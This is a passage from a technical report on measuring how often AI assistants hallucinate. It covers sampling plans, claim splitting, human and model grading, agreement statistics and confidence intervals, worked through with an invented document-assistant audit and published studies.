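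In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, tested it on finance, medicine and law prompts. Van Weelie reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) that responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. A fall from 25% to 8% and a fall from 2.5% to 0.8% would both be 68% reductions, so a buyer needs the starting rate to work out what share of responses still contain errors.

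To test GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI used conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. It measured how often new responses contained any error and how often they repeated the one the user had reported. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also improved on their predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, uses the same test.

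OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in normal use and are not estimates of normal rates. If many of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself, the comparison between models also favours its successor, just as the invented set of 500 questions favours the new version. Counting any error in the response, rather than only repeated errors, also catches new mistakes, but only on the kinds of question that gave the earlier models trouble.

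Astra's gains were largest at the settings where the model answers fastest and reasons least, so a sample has to match the settings people use as well as their questions. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because they account for the vast majority of use.

### Public conversations as a substitute

ChatGPT conversations are private, so outside auditors can't draw a random sample of them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, published by OpenAI, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats with identifying details removed.

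The researchers took about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had each of five newer models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write a new final reply. A judge model checked the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, including fabricated facts. The sample was large enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies. They then compared the rates with estimates from about 200,000 or more real conversations per model.

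WildChat was a fair guide to which behaviours are common and which are rare. The real rates covered four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The average error was a factor of 3.6, and it rose only to 4.0 when the judge could not see the models' private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see either. The researchers also ranked the models by how often they showed each behaviour. The WildChat and real rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

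A factor of 11 is far too wide for an audit threshold, since a predicted rate of 1% could mean a real rate of 0.1% or 11%. Sheahan and Carroll also singled out six behaviours that seemed most connected to tool use and long tasks, and the prediction errors for this group were about 37 times as large as for the rest. The group includes fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, which matter most here. WildChat contains little tool use and few long tasks, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

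WildChat may be more useful to outsiders as a common set of prompts for comparing developers. The researchers ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 prompts. Anthropic's testing tool Petri had also scored 11 of those models, and the two rankings were almost identical. The judge was an OpenAI model, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's products. It checked for any misaligned behaviour, not only hallucinations.

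A company can also use this method with its own logs. Before releasing a new version of an assistant, it can take last month's real conversations, have the new version write the final replies, and grade those. The earlier replies in each conversation still come from the old version, so this works best when most conversations are short.

### A sampling plan for the document assistant

In the invented example, a simple random sample of 400 questions would include only about 80 contract questions, where mistakes do the most harm. So the team divides the month's log into three groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. It takes half of the sample from contracts, which make up only a fifth of the log. Each sampled answer has a weight, which is the number of answers in the log that it represents. The log has 4,000 contract answers and the team samples 200 of them, so each has a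 weight of 4,000 ÷ 200, or 20.

| Stratum (invented figures) | Questions in the month | Sampled | Weight | Wrong answers in sample | Estimated wrong answers in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 4,000 | 200 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Staff policies | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Manuals | 6,000 | 100 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Total | 20,000 | 400 | | 27 | 900 |

The raw share of wrong answers is 27 out of 400, or 6.75%, which is too high because the sample contains so many contract questions. With the weights, the estimate is 900 out of 20,000, or 4.5%. The team gets the same result by multiplying each stratum's error rate by its share of the log:

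0.2 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% = 4.5%

Rates with a different denominator, such as the error rate among attempted answers, need the same weighting in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the assistant attempted 170 of the sampled contract questions, 95 of the policy questions and 85 of the questions about manuals. The weighted total is 3,400 + 9,500 + 5,100 = 18,000 attempted answers in the month. Coverage is therefore 90%, and the error rate among attempted answers is 900 out of 18,000, or 5%.

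The drawback of this plan is that each sampled policy answer represents 100 others, so one more error among those answers would raise the overall estimate by half a percentage point. The confidence interval also has to take the strata into account. But the team gets 200 graded contract answers and can see that contracts have a 10% error rate, which the overall figure of 4.5% would hide.

Before anyone looks at the answers, the team should sort the logged questions into strata by a fixed rule that uses only the question and puts each one in exactly one stratum. If a few contract questions end up in the policy stratum, the overall estimate is still sound as long as the same rule produced the counts for the whole log. The team should draw the sample from the entire month, since questions at the end of a quarter may differ, and keep refusals, repeats and any earlier messages in the conversation.

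Alongside the 400, the team keeps a separate list of 50 questions the assistant has got wrong before. The team reports the result as a count, such as "still wrong on 12 of 50". It leaves this result out of the weighted estimate because nobody knows how many questions in the log each of those 50 represents.

Before launch, the company has no log to sample. It can start with questions that staff have sent to its legal and personnel departments, sort them into the same strata, and estimate how common each kind will be. Employees may ask a machine things they would not ask a colleague, so the company should replace those estimates with counts from the log after the first month.

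## Grading outputs with people and with automated judges

Once the audit team has its sample and verified answers, it has to decide which of the assistant's statements are hallucinations. Two careful graders using the same contract can report different hallucination rates, because they may divide an answer into statements differently or disagree about statements that the contract neither confirms nor contradicts.

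### The grading steps

Suppose the invented document assistant answers a question about repairs: "The supplier has 30 days to repair a defect. It must use original parts, as is usual in this industry, and it pays for transport. I hope this helps."

The grader first splits the answer into four claims, about the 30 days, the original parts, what is usual in the industry, and the cost of transport. The grader then drops anything that nobody could check, such as "I hope this helps", and searches the invented contract for evidence. The contract allows 30 days, requires original parts, makes the supplier pay for transport within the country, and does not mention the industry.

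The grader then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Some schemes have more labels, such as "irrelevant" in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). If two graders choose different labels, a third person settles the dispute and records the reason, so that similar cases get the same label later.

The team still can't calculate a rate from the labels until it decides how to count them. A sensible team might write either of these two sets of rules.

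| Claim (invented) | What the contract contains | Strict rules | Lenient rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days to repair a defect | The same | Sound | Sound |
| Must use original parts | The same | Sound | Sound |
| This is usual in the industry | Nothing | Hallucinated | Dropped |
| Supplier pays for transport | Only within the country | Hallucinated | Sound, omission noted |
| Hallucinated share of claims | | 2 of 4, or 50% | 0 of 3, or 0% |

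The lenient rules count only claims that the contract contradicts, and treat a missing condition as an omission. These rules could suit a general chatbot, which may draw on outside knowledge. This assistant has instructions to use only the passages it receives, so the remark about the industry should count. The transport claim should also count, because an employee who returns a machine from abroad could get an unexpected bill.

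### FActScore and SAFE

Sewon Min and colleagues turned claim-by-claim grading into an automatic measure called FActScore in 2023. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes it, a language model splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and a model then checks each one against a chosen source. The score is

supported facts ÷ all facts

FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for short biographies checked against Wikipedia, which is how researchers first used the method. All three can fail for contracts, where clauses may be vague, an invented penalty matters more than a wrong page number, and an amendment may contradict the original text.

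A model can also get a perfect FActScore by writing very little. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims with web searches and adds a measure of recall to account for short answers. According to *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), the tester chooses how many supported facts, *K*, count as a full answer. If *K* is 20, an answer with five supported facts has a recall of 25%, even if it contains no errors. VeriScore, also from 2024, uses the same measure of recall but extracts only verifiable claims.

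### How splitting changes the score

In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) used three methods to split the same 300 answers to medical questions into claims. FActScore's method produced an average of 28.6 claims per answer, their own method 13.6, and VeriScore 3.9. If each method extracted its average number of claims from an answer, including the same single false one, the share of false claims would be about 3% with FActScore's method, 7% with their own and 26% with VeriScore.

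Splitting answers more finely can also create claims that were not in the original. One of the medical answers contained the advice that "if the tests are rare or uncommon", the patient's doctors may recommend a specialist. FActScore's method turned part of this into the claim "The tests are rare." When the researchers examined the claims from three answers by hand, they judged only 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid, compared with 28 of 39 for their own method and 9 of 10 for VeriScore. Three answers are too few for a reliable comparison. VeriScore's more selective method also extracted no claims from 15% of the 300 answers, so any errors in those answers would go uncounted.

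Splitting answers into claims seems to work better on encyclopaedic text than on medical advice, which is harder to divide because much of it depends on conditions. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers, including biographies. Only one claim misstated the answer, and another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

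A splitting model may also change a claim while copying it. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives the example of a splitter that corrects a wrong birth date, which leads the checker to approve a statement the original model never wrote. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by instructing the splitter to copy claims word for word. But a verbatim copy of "it pays for transport" doesn't identify what "it" refers to. *TriQua* (2026) describes the same trade-off between small claims, which lose their context, and larger ones, which can be marked false because of a single wrong detail. It checks the details separately and gives partial credit.

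Despite these problems, splitting often makes checking more accurate. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports gains on all five of its fact-checking test sets. The gain was only 0.2 percentage points on a set whose claims were already single facts, but 25.8 points on dense scientific statements. The best size for the pieces depends on which mistakes the team can tolerate. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) found that splitting sentence by sentence caught more hallucinations, while extracting claims from the answer as a whole tended to produce a larger share of correct flags.

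A team that compares claim-level hallucination rates over time should keep the same splitting model and instructions, and regrade some old answers if either changes. The share of answers with at least one hallucination depends less on splitting, because an answer with a false sentence counts once even if that sentence is split into three claims.

### Written rules and blind grading

Human graders need written rules with examples of borderline cases. For *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about sound recordings and wrote a rule for each question in the form "Hallucinated if... Grounded if...". One of their examples pairs a solo piano recording with a question about which violin technique the player uses. A rule that requires the model to correct the question's mistake would count the reply "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip" as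 hallucinated, although the reply invents nothing. The researchers compared an automated judge's verdicts with human labels and revised the rules when a disagreement exposed a fault like this.

Human graders also regraded responses from two older audio benchmarks. They found much lower hallucination rates than the benchmarks' own scoring had, partly because that scoring counted responses that admitted uncertainty or corrected a misleading question as hallucinations.

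Graders also shouldn't know which model or version wrote an answer. Someone who has spent a month fixing the assistant may grade the new version's answers more leniently. The team can remove names and dates and mix old and new answers in one list, though a distinctive writing style may still reveal the version. Graders should record their own labels before seeing those of other graders or an automated judge.

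### Double grading and Cohen's kappa

When two people grade the same answers independently, their disagreements show how clear the grading rules are. In the invented audit, two reviewers each grade all 170 contract answers in the sample.

| Invented counts | B: hallucinated | B: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hallucinated | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| A: sound | 3 | 146 | 149 |
| Total | 19 | 151 | 170 |

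They agree on 162 of 170 answers, or 95.3%. This is less impressive than it seems, because most answers are sound. A reviewer who marked every answer as sound would still agree with A on 149 of them, or 88%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If each reviewer handed out the same number of labels at random, both would mark an answer as hallucinated 21/170 × 19/170 of the time, or 1.4%, and both would mark it as sound 149/170 × 151/170 of the time, or 77.9%. Chance agreement is therefore about 79.2%. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the reviewers achieved:

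κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.953 − 0.792) ÷ (1 − 0.792) ≈ 0.77

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The careless reviewer would score 0.

Researchers often describe values between about 0.6 and 0.8 as substantial agreement, but the disputed answers may matter more to the audit than that label. Counting only the answers that both reviewers marked as hallucinated would give a rate of 16 out of 170, or 9%, while counting those that either reviewer marked would give 24 out of 170, or 14%. A third reviewer decides that four of the eight disputed answers contain hallucinations, which brings the total to the 20 wrong contract answers in the team's estimate. Each disputed answer has a weight of 20, so the eight together represent 160 answers a month.

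Kappa can't show whether the reviewers are right, because they may share a mistake.

### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest human-graded audits so far, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reports where possible. After the organisers removed the assistants' names, 271 journalists graded the answers, including 2,709 to the shared questions.

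The journalists rated each answer on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations
- sourcing
- the separation of opinion from fact
- editorialising, meaning value judgements that the cited report did not contain
- context

For each criterion, the journalists could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". A significant accuracy issue was one that could materially mislead the reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts as they stood on the day the assistant gave it.

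The headline figure of 45% is the share of answers with at least one significant issue of any kind, so it is not a hallucination rate. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing links to sources. Accuracy problems affected 20% of answers and missing context 14%. A true answer could therefore count towards the 45% if it had no link or left out important background.

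The accuracy figure is closer to a hallucination rate, but it leaves out some unsupported claims that the journalists recorded in the sourcing category. The published percentages don't separate those claims from missing links, so the study doesn't give the hallucination rate an audit needs.

The ranking of assistants also depends on the criterion. Gemini did worst overall, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. Copilot was next worst, at half that rate. But on factual accuracy, excluding the separate check of quotations, Gemini had the fewest significant issues (94 of 675 answers, or 14%) and ChatGPT had the most (135 of 678, or 20%).

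The organisers gave the journalists written and video briefings with examples, and each broadcaster's team checked every significant issue its journalists had reported. Those checks were better at removing false alarms than at finding errors the journalists had missed. The study's methodology doesn't mention independent double grading or report a kappa. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across 23 sets of grades, and the EBU and BBC acknowledge that differences between graders probably explain some of that range. The overall figure is good evidence that problems were common in mid-2025, but the study is a poor basis for comparing countries.

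Only the BBC had results from an earlier round. Its share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the first round included some paid versions of the assistants. EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), Advanced Television's July report on an EBU event, still quoted the 2025 figures.

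Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has since begun a separate human-graded series. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots questions every day for ten weeks and graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current or applied one nation's rules to the whole UK. Asking repeatedly also showed that some answers changed from one day to the next. The EBU and BBC study could not detect such changes because each set of grades included only one answer per assistant to each question.

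### Entailment classifiers

Because people can't grade thousands of answers every week, many teams automate at least part of the grading. The cheaper kind of automated grader is an entailment classifier, a small model trained to estimate whether one text follows from another. A well-known example is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), from the AI company Vectara. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, HHEM compares a generated statement with a source and scores it from 0 (a hallucination) to 1 (consistent with the source). Vectara recommends a cut-off of 0.5, below which a statement fails.

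If the team raises the cut-off to 0.7, the classifier will catch more hallucinations but also fail more sound statements. Vectara trained HHEM partly on summaries, so it may behave differently on contract questions. The team should choose its cut-off by trying several on answers that people have already graded.

HHEM is fast and cheap enough to score all 20,000 monthly answers. But it checks only whether an answer is faithful to its source text, so it would give a high score to an answer that correctly repeats an outdated contract.

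### Model judges and their agreement with people

A model judge is a general language model, so it can apply written rules, compare several documents and explain its verdict. Some judges can also search the web. For questions that need outside facts, the one Soi and colleagues built can assess what it finds and search again before it decides. The audit team then has to check the evidence as well as the verdict, because a web page may be out of date or repeat the error being tested.

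Automated judges agree with people most often on short factual answers. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5 mini matched the majority verdict of five people on 99 of 100 trivia answers. The other answer was "I don't know", which GPT-5 mini graded as a refusal and the people graded as wrong. A clearer grading rule would have prevented this disagreement.

Automated judges agree with people less on harder tasks. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports that its judge matched people on all 200 answers when it only had to distinguish refusals from hallucinations. On two other tasks, agreement was 83.3%, with a kappa of 0.750, and 85.8%, with a kappa of 0.742. The second task has a lower kappa despite its higher agreement because more of that agreement could have come from chance. For citations, *FACTUM* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.68 between the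 judge and people, close to the 0.71 between the two people. Because the two people disagreed with each other this much, a perfect match with one of them would be weak evidence that the judge was accurate.

A single agreement figure also does not show which way a judge errs. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's grades with human labels on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and found 95.3% agreement. The judge missed 4 of 873 wrong answers, a sensitivity of 99.5%. But it marked 83 of 980 right answers as wrong, a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, typically because they were hedged or incomplete.

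About half of those answers were wrong, a higher share than in most audits. If only 5 in 100 answers were wrong, the same judge would flag those 5 and about 8 correct ones. A team that knows both of the judge's error rates can correct for this when it estimates the hallucination rate. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found a similar problem. At best, about half of the claims its automatic verifier flagged were real hallucinations, so trusting the verifier would have roughly doubled the count.

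Some false alarms are disagreements about how strictly to apply a rule. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because the model applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. Graders could disagree about the transport claim in the invented answer for the same reason.

Human labels contain mistakes too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-examined summaries on which model judges disagreed with the original labels. They chose "hallucination" in 83% of these conflicts in one set and 73% in the other, and the judges' measured accuracy rose under the new labels. Some of the original graders probably missed errors, although the two reviewers tended to choose "hallucination" at any sign of inconsistency.

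### Known faults of model judges

A language model used as a judge may favour its own writing. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognise their own summaries, and that models which recognised their own text better also favoured it more. Both models are now old, and a model that prefers its own summaries won't necessarily overlook false statements in them. Still, a team comparing two suppliers' models should avoid using either as the only judge. The team can also measure the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate separately for each supplier's answers.

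A judge without good evidence may accept a false statement, such as the invented 5% penalty, because it sounds plausible. The judge therefore needs the contract and should quote the passage that supports each claim. Even then, it may rely on a passage that matches the claim's wording but applies to a different situation, such as a penalty clause for another type of delivery.

The hardest errors for an automated judge to find are those it would make itself. If the assistant and the judge learned the same false date in training, the judge will mark it correct. Adding more judges may not help. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, each pair of leading models agreed on more than 97% of trivia answers, but models with similar training can agree on a mistake. Giving the judge verified answers reduces this risk because it then relies less on what it learned in training.

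Planting known errors is one way to look for such blind spots. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) used medical answers, some with hallucinations that the researchers had inserted. They sent 834 sections of these answers to adjudicators. Human annotators had disagreed with each other on 402 of them, and GPT-5 alone had reported an error in another 389. A further 35 contained an inserted hallucination that both the annotators and GPT-5 had missed, so without a record of the insertions, everyone would have appeared to agree that those sections had no errors.

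In the invented audit, people grade all 400 sampled responses, and an automated judge grades them separately. The team compares the two sets of labels, sends disagreements to a third reviewer, and calculates the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. It also inserts 50 false terms into copies of sound answers and counts how many the judge finds, though inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. If the team revises the judge's instructions after seeing these results, it measures both rates again on answers not used in the revision. It does the same when the supplier updates the judge model, since a change in the judge could otherwise look like a change in the assistant.

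## Estimating the rate and its uncertainty

The hallucination rate is the share of sampled answers that reviewers label as hallucinations. Before comparing this rate with a limit, the audit team has to estimate how far random sampling error and any mistakes by an automated judge could have moved it. Grading more answers reduces the sampling error but not the judge's mistakes.

### A confidence interval for the rate

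Suppose that in a later month the team draws a simple random sample of 400 of the invented assistant's 20,000 answers, and reviewers find at least one hallucination in 12 of them. The estimated rate is 12 ÷ 400, or 3.0% of answers, which would mean 600 bad answers that month. The Wilson interval, a standard method for yes-or-no results, gives the range around it:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

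Here *p* is the sample rate (0.03), *n* is the sample size (400), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives (0.0348 ± 0.0174) ÷ 1.0096, or about 1.7% to 5.2%. If the team repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval here corresponds to roughly 340 to 1,030 bad answers for the month.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 1.3% to 4.7% here. It works badly when errors are rare. With two bad answers in 400, its lower limit is below zero, and with none, its range is 0% to 0%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations of small AI evaluations and recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results in samples of 15 to 100. At those sizes, Arawjo advises against the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by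 repeatedly resampling the data. Its intervals were too narrow nearly everywhere in the simulations.

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many answers. If reviewers found 48 bad answers in 1,600, the rate would still be 3.0%, with an interval of 2.3% to 4.0%. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which answers were sampled. A faulty answer key can shift the measured rate by several percentage points, and a larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting that error.

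### When the sample contains no errors

A sample without a single hallucination doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* sound answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean sample is approximately

3 ÷ *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 answers it gives 1%, and the exact calculation agrees, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.049. A team that finds no hallucinations in 300 answers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. At 20,000 answers a month, that leaves room for up to 200 bad ones.

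The rule matters most for rare, serious errors. If none of the 400 sampled answers contains an invented contract penalty, the rate of such answers could still be as high as 0.75%, or 150 a month. To support a claim of "below 0.1%", the team would need about 3,000 randomly chosen answers without a single case. (Whether a clean sample is good enough to pass a system depends on the threshold, which the next section covers.)

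### Claims from the same answer

If reviewers grade claims instead of whole answers, and each of the 400 answers makes 10 claims, the sample contains 4,000 claims. This sample gives less information about the error rate than 4,000 claims from separate answers would, because false claims tend to occur together in the same answers.

Suppose the 12 bad answers contain two false claims each, so 24 of the 4,000 claims, or 0.6%, are false. If a reviewer picks one of those false claims and then another claim from the same answer, the chance that the second is also false is 1 in 9, or 11%. That is far above 0.6%, and it corresponds to a within-answer correlation of about 0.1. (A correlation of 0 would mean that claims are independent, and 1 would mean that all the claims in an answer are true or false together.)

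For *m* independent claims, the variance of the number of false ones is *m* times the variance for a single claim. Correlation adds a term for every pair of claims, which multiplies the total by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *ρ* is the correlation. This factor is the design effect. With 10 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 4,000 claims carry the information of 4,000 ÷ 1.9, or about 2,100 independent ones. The Wilson interval for the share of false claims widens from 0.40–0.89% to 0.35–1.03%. With a correlation of 1, the design effect would be 10, and the team would learn no more from 4,000 claims than from 400 answers.

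Published audits do not always allow for this. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026), an audit of a system that turns spoken care reports into structured notes, gives Wilson intervals but warns that they ignore clustering of errors within each report. Repeated tests create a similar problem. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* ran the same questions through four search set-ups, three times each, and its verifier flagged 606 claims. Only 160 were distinct, so counting all 606 as independent would greatly exaggerate the precision of any rate based on them.

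The simplest solution is to compute the interval for answers, because the team draws them one at a time. A team that needs a claim rate can apply the design effect, or resample whole answers with all their claims and measure how much the rate varies between resamples. The interval for that month's rate remains valid even if questions repeat in the log, because the team still selects each answer separately. But repeated questions make the result a weaker guide to next month, when employees may ask about something else.

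### Intervals for stratified samples

In the earlier invented audit, the team sampled 200 answers about contracts, 100 about staff policies and 100 about manuals, and weighted the results to get an overall rate of 4.5%. The variance of a stratified estimate is the sum, over all the strata, of

*W*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

where *W* is the stratum's share of the log, *p* is its error rate and *n* is its sample size. Contracts contribute 0.000018, policies 0.000049 and manuals 0.000043. The square root of the total is about 1.05 percentage points, and 1.96 times that gives an interval of about 2.4% to 6.6%. This is approximate, because the policy sample contains only two errors. Even so, policies contribute almost half of the variance, since they make up half of the log.

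A simple random sample of 400 with the same error rate would have given almost the same overall interval, but stratifying gave the team a more precise estimate for contracts. The team found 20 errors in 200 contract answers, for a Wilson interval of 6.6% to 14.9%. A simple random sample would have included only about 80 contract answers, and eight errors among them would give an interval of 5.2% to 18.5%.

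If the team cared only about the overall rate, it would do best to sample each stratum in proportion to *W*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), a rule known as Neyman allocation. It would then sample about 123 contract, 143 policy and 134 manual answers, which would cut the margin from 2.1 points to 1.9. The rule requires error rates that are unknown before the audit, but last month's would serve as a rough guide.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the allocation matters. They simulated auditors who could check only some of the answers to multiple-choice benchmarks. The benchmarks had complete answer keys, so the researchers could compare each estimate with the true value. In one test, GPT-5.5 answered 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, and rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. The researchers grouped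 the answers by stated confidence, drew random samples from each group, and repeated every simulated audit 5,000 times.

| How auditors split 200 checks | Typical error in the estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equally between groups | 4.56 points |
| In proportion to group size | 2.46 points |
| Neyman allocation, using the true results | 2.41 points |

The standard formula gives a typical error of about 2.8 points for a simple random sample of 200. Proportional sampling was therefore a modest improvement, while an equal split was much worse than not grouping, because it put too many checks in small groups. Proportional sampling also came within 0.05 points of the ideal without needing any results in advance. The models' stated confidence was often far too high, but that does not bias the estimate, because random checks within each group measure its error rate directly. For grouping to help,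 the groups only have to differ in their error rates.

Auditors can also use strata to focus review on suspicious cases. In the cardiology study, a second judge re-examined a sample of 300 claims that the automatic verifier had accepted, and disputed 11. A doctor then reviewed all 11 disputed claims and 89 of the other 289, without seeing any automated verdict. Three of the 11 were wrong, compared with two of the 89. Pooling the 100 reviewed claims would give an error rate of 5%, but that overrepresents the disputed claims. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives 3.2%, with an interval of 0.7% to 6.7%, so between 95 and 963 of the 14,274 accepted claims could be wrong.

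### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A team that knows an automated judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate can estimate the true hallucination rate from the share of answers the judge flags. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Let *r* be the true hallucination rate, *S* the judge's sensitivity, *F* its false-alarm rate and *f* the share of answers it flags. The flagged answers consist of real hallucinations that the judge caught and sound answers that it flagged by mistake:

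*f* = *S* × *r* + *F* × (1 − *r*)

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*f* − *F*) ÷ (*S* − *F*)

In the invented example, the judge flags 725 of 10,000 answers, or 7.25%. Its sensitivity is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 5%, so the corrected rate is (0.0725 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 3.0%. If 300 answers are hallucinated, the judge flags 240 of them, along with 485 (5%) of the 9,700 sound answers. This gives the observed 725 flags, about a third of which are correct.

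When hallucinations are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same 725 flags would give a corrected rate of 4.3%; at 6%, they would give 1.7%. Raising or lowering the sensitivity by 10 points changes the corrected rate only to 2.6% or 3.5%, respectively.

### How the judge's error rates widen the interval

The team knows the judge's two error rates only from a sample of answers that people have also graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes this uncertainty. They treat correct answers as the class to detect, so their "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. In the terms used here, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

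[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *r*²*S*(1 − *S*)/*h* + (1 − *r*)²*F*(1 − *F*)/*s*] ÷ (*S* − *F*)²

where *n* is the number of answers the judge grades, *h* is the number of hallucinated answers used to measure its sensitivity, and *s* is the number of sound answers used to measure its false-alarm rate. More automatic grades shrink only the first term.

| What the invented team knows | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
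|---|---|---|
| 10,000 judge grades, both error rates known exactly | 3.0% | 2.3–3.7% |
| 10,000 judge grades, error rates from 50 hallucinated and 400 sound answers | 3.0% | 0.1–5.9% |
| 10,000 judge grades, error rates from 50 hallucinated and 2,000 sound answers | 3.0% | 1.5–4.5% |
| 400 human grades and no judge | 3.0% | 1.7–5.2% |

The interval in the second row is wider than the one from 400 human grades alone, even though the judge graded 10,000 answers. More than 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. A version of the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for small samples runs from 0% to 5.7%. The 50 hallucinated answers are also hard to collect, because at a rate of 3% people would have to check about 1,700 random answers to find that many. Taking them from the answers the judge flagged would be quicker, but it would make the judge's sensitivity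 look like 100%, since those are all hallucinations it caught.

In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 test answers and 200 human-graded ones, 95% intervals corrected for the judge's errors contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the judge's raw score almost never did, except at a few accuracy levels where its two kinds of error canceled out.

Clustering and judge errors can occur together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used a classifier to decide whether two review comments were similar. To get an interval for the corrected share of similar pairs, the researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time also drawing new values for the classifier's error rates from their likely ranges. An audit team that grades claims could likewise resample whole answers and draw new values for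 the judge's error rates each time.

### Where the correction breaks down

The formula can return a negative rate. If the judge flagged only 4% of the invented answers, the corrected rate would be −1.3%. The team should treat a negative result as zero with a wide interval, and check whether the false-alarm rate has fallen since it was measured. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audited recommendations for titles missing from the catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates for one film collection were negative. One of the judge's error rates there was estimated from only three labels.

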